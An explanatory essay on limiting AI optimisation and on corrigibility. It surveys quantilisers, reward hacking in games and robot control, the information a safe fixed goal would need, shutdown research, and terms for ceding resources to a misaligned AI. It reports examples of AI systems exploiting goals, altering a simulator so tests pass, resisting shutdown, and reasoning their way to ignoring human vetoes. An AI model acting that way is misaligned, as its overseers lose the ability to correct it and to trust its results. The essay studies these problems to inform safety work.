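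A quantiliser does address the worry that a lazy AI might build a maximiser to do its work. People rarely do this, so a base distribution modelled on human behaviour gives it a tiny probability, which the quantiliser can raise by at most a fixed factor. The same is true of seizing control of the world's resources.

### Where the guarantee runs out

Taylor found that quantilisers do badly when they make many decisions in a row. Choosing two actions separately, each from the top 12.5 per cent, can make a particular pair 8 × 8 = 64 times as likely as before, whereas choosing the pair together limits the factor to 8. After ten separate choices from the top tenth, the factor can reach ten billion.

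If the harms of separate choices add up, this doesn't matter, because the total is still at most ten times what it would have been. The danger is harm that comes from a combination of choices. For example, an AI might buy or sell one share every minute while another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then runs the result as a program. Every trade would look ordinary, but a million of them could spell out the code of a dangerous AI. The example is far-fetched, but an AI that ran a company for ten years would make many choices whose effects did combine.

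The base distribution can also be a poor starting point. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how much better an action can be than the AI's goal implies. Otherwise, human behaviour might be acceptable on average only because large unnoticed benefits offset large unnoticed harms, and a quantiliser could keep the harms and lose the benefits. With no limit on how much better or worse an action can be than the goal implies, only imitating people has a guarantee.

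Carey also tried the method on three simple games, giving the AI a misleading goal in each. AIs that maximised the goal exploited it every time. In pinball, one trapped the ball between two bumpers and scored points indefinitely. Quantilisers beat the maximisers in all three games, but clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the game with a hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's less technical account, *when to use quantilization*, leaves open whether any important real task meets the conditions.

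Current robots face the same trade-off. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The system generates N candidate actions and carries out the one that a checking program scores highest. As N grew, the system increasingly chose actions whose scores were too high. A softer rule picks an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked. The unassisted robot completed 43.8 per cent of its tasks safely, and with 75 candidates, good settings of the softer rule raised that by about 8 or 9 percentage points. The softest setting lost most of that gain, and no single setting was best in every case.

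Limiting optimisation can't make up for a bad goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that optimising less strongly does not fix an unreliable measure of success, so developers have to both limit optimisation and improve the measure.

### How much a safe fixed goal would have to specify

Developers could instead try to make the goal so accurate that an AI could pursue it without limit. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy estimate how much information such a goal would need if it scored only outcomes and stayed fixed once the AI started work.

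Their definition of catastrophe uses two reference points. An AI that knows nothing about the world or people's wishes is useless but harmless, like a robot with an untrained controller that falls over, so its value is roughly that of carrying on without AI. A superintelligence that pursues a goal unrelated to people's wishes is far worse, with a value usually close to 0. Performance is catastrophic if its expected value is below a chosen threshold between these two. By this definition, a one-tenth world worth 0.9 could be a catastrophe only if carrying on without the AI were worth more than 0.9.

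Let V be the threshold, and let v be slightly above the value of pursuing an unrelated goal. Let p be the highest chance, averaged over the environments the AI might face, that a capable AI could bring about any one particular outcome. To keep expected value at V or above, the goal must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{v} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-v}\right]$$

bits of information about what people want. The part in brackets reflects how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because that outcome may turn out to be impossible. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being possible, the designers need a list of about a million safe ones before they can expect to find one the AI can reach.

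With V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p = one in a billion, the formula gives about 4 billion bits, or only half a gigabyte. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy expect the real figure to be far higher because each outcome is an entire future history. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a goal would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. That is false of human values, since someone who knows that people would hate a plague in Paris can guess how they would feel about one in Rome. A second theorem shows that the requirement can still be enormous when the AI generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Real values probably have more structure than that, but nobody has calculated how much this would reduce the requirement.

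The paper's example of a catastrophe involves an AI that maintains the software for a power grid. Its goal is to have few outages and good results in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. The operators could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but could not list every such trick in advance.

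The paper's more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law, concerns an AI that can't pursue its goal without limit. Let P₀ be a random choice among the best plans available to someone who knows nothing. The AI chooses a new distribution P over plans to maximise

$$\lambda \times (\text{expected score on its goal}) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

where KL measures how far P has moved from P₀ and λ sets how hard the AI optimises. However few bits the goal contains, some goal of that size and some λ above 0 make people better off than they would be without the AI. The solution is the Boltzmann optimiser from the railway junction. If scores run from 0 to 1, it makes no plan more than e^λ times as likely as before, so a λ of 2.3 gives the same factor of 10 as picking from the top tenth.

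The theorem proves only that a suitable value of λ exists. The improvement might be tiny, and developers who set λ too high could get the catastrophe instead. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to an earlier version or stopping its training early. Both methods also limit how useful the AI can be, so the paper recommends studying goals that people keep updating.

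### Changing the goal along the way

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people review the AI's work at regular intervals and can keep its goal, replace the goal or switch the AI off. Reviews alone don't guarantee safety, because the AI could ruin a good that its goal omits for an imperceptible gain in one that the goal includes. If people know nothing else about the AI, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

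The result changes if the AI is efficient, meaning it gives up a good omitted from its goal only to get more of the goods included. People should then include in its goal the goods that currently add the most value for the resources they use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps towards such a goal always make people better off. The gains continue after each review as long as the AI doesn't change the world too much between reviews.

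In the website example, an AI that works only on revenue and engagement quality helps at first because those goods start out scarcer. The total rises from 18 to its maximum of 20 if people step in when all four goods are equal. If they wait to review the site until revenue and quality have each reached 6, the total is about 19.5, still better than at the start. If they wait until those two each reach 7, diversity and well-being have each fallen to 1 and the total is 16.

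Another method is to forbid the AI to change anything its goal leaves out. With diversity and well-being held at their starting level of 6, the total on the website rises to about 19.5 without any reviews. Combining the methods leads to the best possible state. At each review, people tell the AI to trade between the good currently most worth increasing and the one least worth increasing, and to leave everything else alone. But nobody can list everything the AI should leave alone.

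All these gains depend on people noticing the decline in time and on the AI accepting a new goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the AI must not interfere with people's ability to change it.

### Whether a capable AI would accept correction

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction, including shutdown and changes to its goal. Soares and colleagues set out the idea in 2015. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they also wanted such an AI to avoid deceiving people and to repair its safety measures if they broke. The philosopher Elliott Thornley works on the narrower problem of designing an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the ban on causing the press, since people might want an AI to ask for a shutdown if it was about to do something catastrophic.

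Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that corrigibility would survive as AIs became more capable. In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, from the supplement to their book, they start with a joke about a man who is glad he doesn't like spinach, because if he did he would eat it, and he can't stand it. The joke works because a person who came to like spinach would lose nothing. But people would refuse a pill that made them want to commit murder, because they object to the murders themselves and not only to how they would feel about them. An AI that cares about paperclips would have the same reason to refuse a new goal, and a more capable AI would be better at refusing. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints the argument to explain why MIRI is so confident that alignment is difficult.

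The argument assumes that the AI regards its goal as settled. *The Veto Variable* (2026) holds that any such AI, whatever its goal, has a reason to treat human vetoes as a drawback, but accepts that an AI can have a reason to favor them if it is unsure what it should want. Suppose an AI thinks a plan is equally likely to gain or lose 1 unit of value by people's standards. Going ahead is worth 0 on average. If people know which outcome the plan would have and can switch the AI off, leaving the decision to them is worth 0.5 on average, because they would allow the plan only if it would gain value.

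The AI's incentive to accept correction weakens as it learns. If a good plan is worth 1, a bad one −1 and a stopped one 0, an AI that is 99 per cent sure its plan is good expects 0.98 from going ahead and 0.99 from leaving the decision to people. But if it also thinks people would wrongly stop one good plan in twenty, the value of leaving the decision to them drops to 0.94, and the AI does better by ignoring them. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason for a weak AI to accept correction, but a poor one for an AI that knows better than people or believes it does.

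Christiano thinks a roughly corrigible AI would help people find and fix its remaining faults and so become more corrigible, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Training that rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown might produce such an AI. *The Veto Variable* concludes that no result yet decides between the two views. A paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), reports that unfinished tasks make some leading language models resist shutdown. This is a warning about current training, but it doesn't show that better training would fail.

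Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal gives it a reason to resist correction. Their AI would ask for advice before doing anything irreversible. If it noticed that it was using more resources than it needed, it would cut back and check with its user, because people can't get back what it has already used. The paper is a research plan and reports no experiments.

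In one example from Potham and Harms, a user orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and the AI refuses. By their definition, the refusal is not corrigible, because the AI is serving something other than its user's control. A perfectly corrigible AI would let only the people in charge of it fix a bad goal, and they might be the source of the problem. Potham and Harms therefore want certification, audits and legal liability for whoever gives the orders, as well as some technical limits that no order could override.

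### Restraint instead of alignment

A proposal from early 2025, listed on the EA Forum's *AI alignment* page, is that developers should aim for restraint instead of alignment. An AI is restrained if it has no goal that calls for ever more resources, whether as an end or a means. This rules out maximising paperclips, profit or moral good, but allows finding a cure for cancer. The main aim is to prevent any single set of values from taking over the future, even one chosen with good intentions. Restrained AIs would have little reason to seek that much power, so values could keep changing as they always have.

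Giving AIs small goals is an attractive way to make partial mismatch tolerable, because an error in a small goal can do less damage. But it is hard to tell which goals are small. One reader asked about a pair of AIs, one told to write a plan for maximising profit and the other told to carry out the plan, whatever it was. Each task has a clear end, but together the two AIs act as a single AI that maximises profit.

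A more serious objection is that restraint could make one AI's errors tolerable without protecting people from unrestrained AIs, which would outcompete restrained ones. If an unrestrained AI began with a thousandth of all resources and its holdings grew 10 per cent a year faster than everyone else's, it would have nine tenths of the total after about 96 years. The proposal's answer is that enough restrained AIs could work together to stop it if they cared enough about not being dominated, though this would probably take more of them than if they were aligned AIs with larger ambitions. It would also take a concerted effort to prevent unrestrained AIs from being built.

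### Five conditions for an acceptable share

Suppose an AI would take a tenth of the world's resources for ends people don't share. People might accept this if the share cannot grow, involves no suffering, is not taken from existing people without their consent, and does not entirely remove any essential good, and if people can reverse the arrangement. Hard cases show that most of these conditions need more exact wording, though each sounds reasonable.

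A cap on the AI's resources could be a fraction of the total or a fixed amount. A fixed amount is fairer, because the AI's fraction can rise without the AI taking anything. If it holds a tenth of the resources and people let half of their nine tenths go to ruin, its fraction rises to about 18 per cent. But an AI could stay within a fixed amount and still gain control of everything else. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes how a superintelligence might gradually displace human government just by doing its job well, as people saw it outperform them on one problem after another. A cap on resources would not prevent that, so the condition has to limit the AI's influence over people's decisions as well.

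A literal ban on suffering would allow the AI to fill its tenth with lifeless metal, but not with contented workers who sometimes hurt themselves. The nine tenths that people keep would also violate it. A better rule would forbid the AI to create lives that are bad for those who live them, and require it to protect any conscious beings in its territory as well as a decent human society would. People would still need to inspect that territory, because machinery that looks inert might be running minds in distress, and nobody yet has a reliable test for consciousness.

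Consent is difficult when people disagree. If 99 per cent of eight billion people voted to lease some empty star systems to the AI, 80 million would still have voted no. Requiring everybody to agree would let one person block any bargain. A majority seems enough for stars that nobody owns, much as a majority can decide what to do with public land, but anyone who would lose a home or a life should have a veto.

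The condition about essential goods is too weak if it forbids only their complete removal. An AI might keep people rich, healthy and safe but let them decide only trivial things, such as the colour of their houses, which would leave them some freedom but hardly enough. If value is the product of five goods, each must stay at about 98 per cent of its best level to keep the total at nine tenths of its maximum. That requirement is much stricter than necessary if value is a sum. Since nobody has a complete list of essential goods, people would also need a way to complain about one that had been overlooked.

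A promise to hand the resources back is not enough to make the arrangement reversible. An AI could turn paperclips back into raw material, but it couldn't recover burnt fuel. If it used up 1 per cent of its remaining fuel each year, it would have consumed about 40 per cent after 50 years. People might also forget how to run what they had handed over. And if the AI is a person that acquired its share fairly, taking the share back could be theft. A lease avoids this last problem because both sides know from the start that it will end.

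The conditions are a standard for what to accept, not a ranking of outcomes. A world that fails one of them may still be far better than extinction, and people whose only alternative is extinction should prefer it.

### Three worlds that are one tenth paperclips

In the first world, people have settled 900 star systems, and an AI leases 100 uninhabited ones under a treaty that most people voted for. It makes paperclips out of dead planets, runs no conscious minds there and lets inspectors in. The lease lasts 50 years, and people can refuse to renew it. They govern themselves and have kept the skills and the means to shut down the AI's factories.

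This world passes because, although the AI has a tenth of the resources in use, people who end the lease permanently lose only some rock and energy out of about 10²² reachable star systems, which is almost nothing even on the linear view. The weak point is whether the AI would leave, so the verdict depends on the AI being corrigible or on people having enough power to enforce the treaty.

The second world has the same treaty, but the AI plans its factories with detailed simulations full of conscious beings, most of whom live in misery. This divergence is not tolerable, although the outcome share is the same and the people in the other 900 systems may notice no difference. People should stop the simulations at once, because their right to end the lease in 50 years does nothing for those who suffer in the meantime. They should not have approved the AI if they knew it would run these simulations.

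The third world is harder to judge. By a similar vote, people let the AI have 2 billion distant galaxies for good. It fills them with inert paperclips and leaves the other 18 billion alone. As the universe expands, travel between the AI's galaxies and people's eventually becomes impossible, so the AI can't come back for more, and people can't take its galaxies back or check that nothing there is suffering.

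| Condition | Leased systems | Lease with simulations | Distant galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped and unable to grow | Yes | Yes | Yes, once out of reach |
| No suffering | Yes | No | Yes at first, but nobody can check later |
| Consent | Yes | Yes | Yes, from people alive now |
| Essential goods remain | Yes | Yes for people, no for the simulated | Yes |
| Reversible | Yes | Only for the future | No |

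On the linear view, the third world is as bad as a one in ten risk of extinction, imposed on all later generations by a single vote. The loss is much smaller if value has a low ceiling, and most people alive today would never miss the galaxies. Carlsmith's tolerance for harmless neighbours also counts in favour of the third world, if the AI can have a fair claim to anything.

What is tolerable also depends on the alternatives. If people can wait and offer a lease instead, they should, because they could still make the gift later. But even on the linear view, the permanent gift is better than an AI with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.
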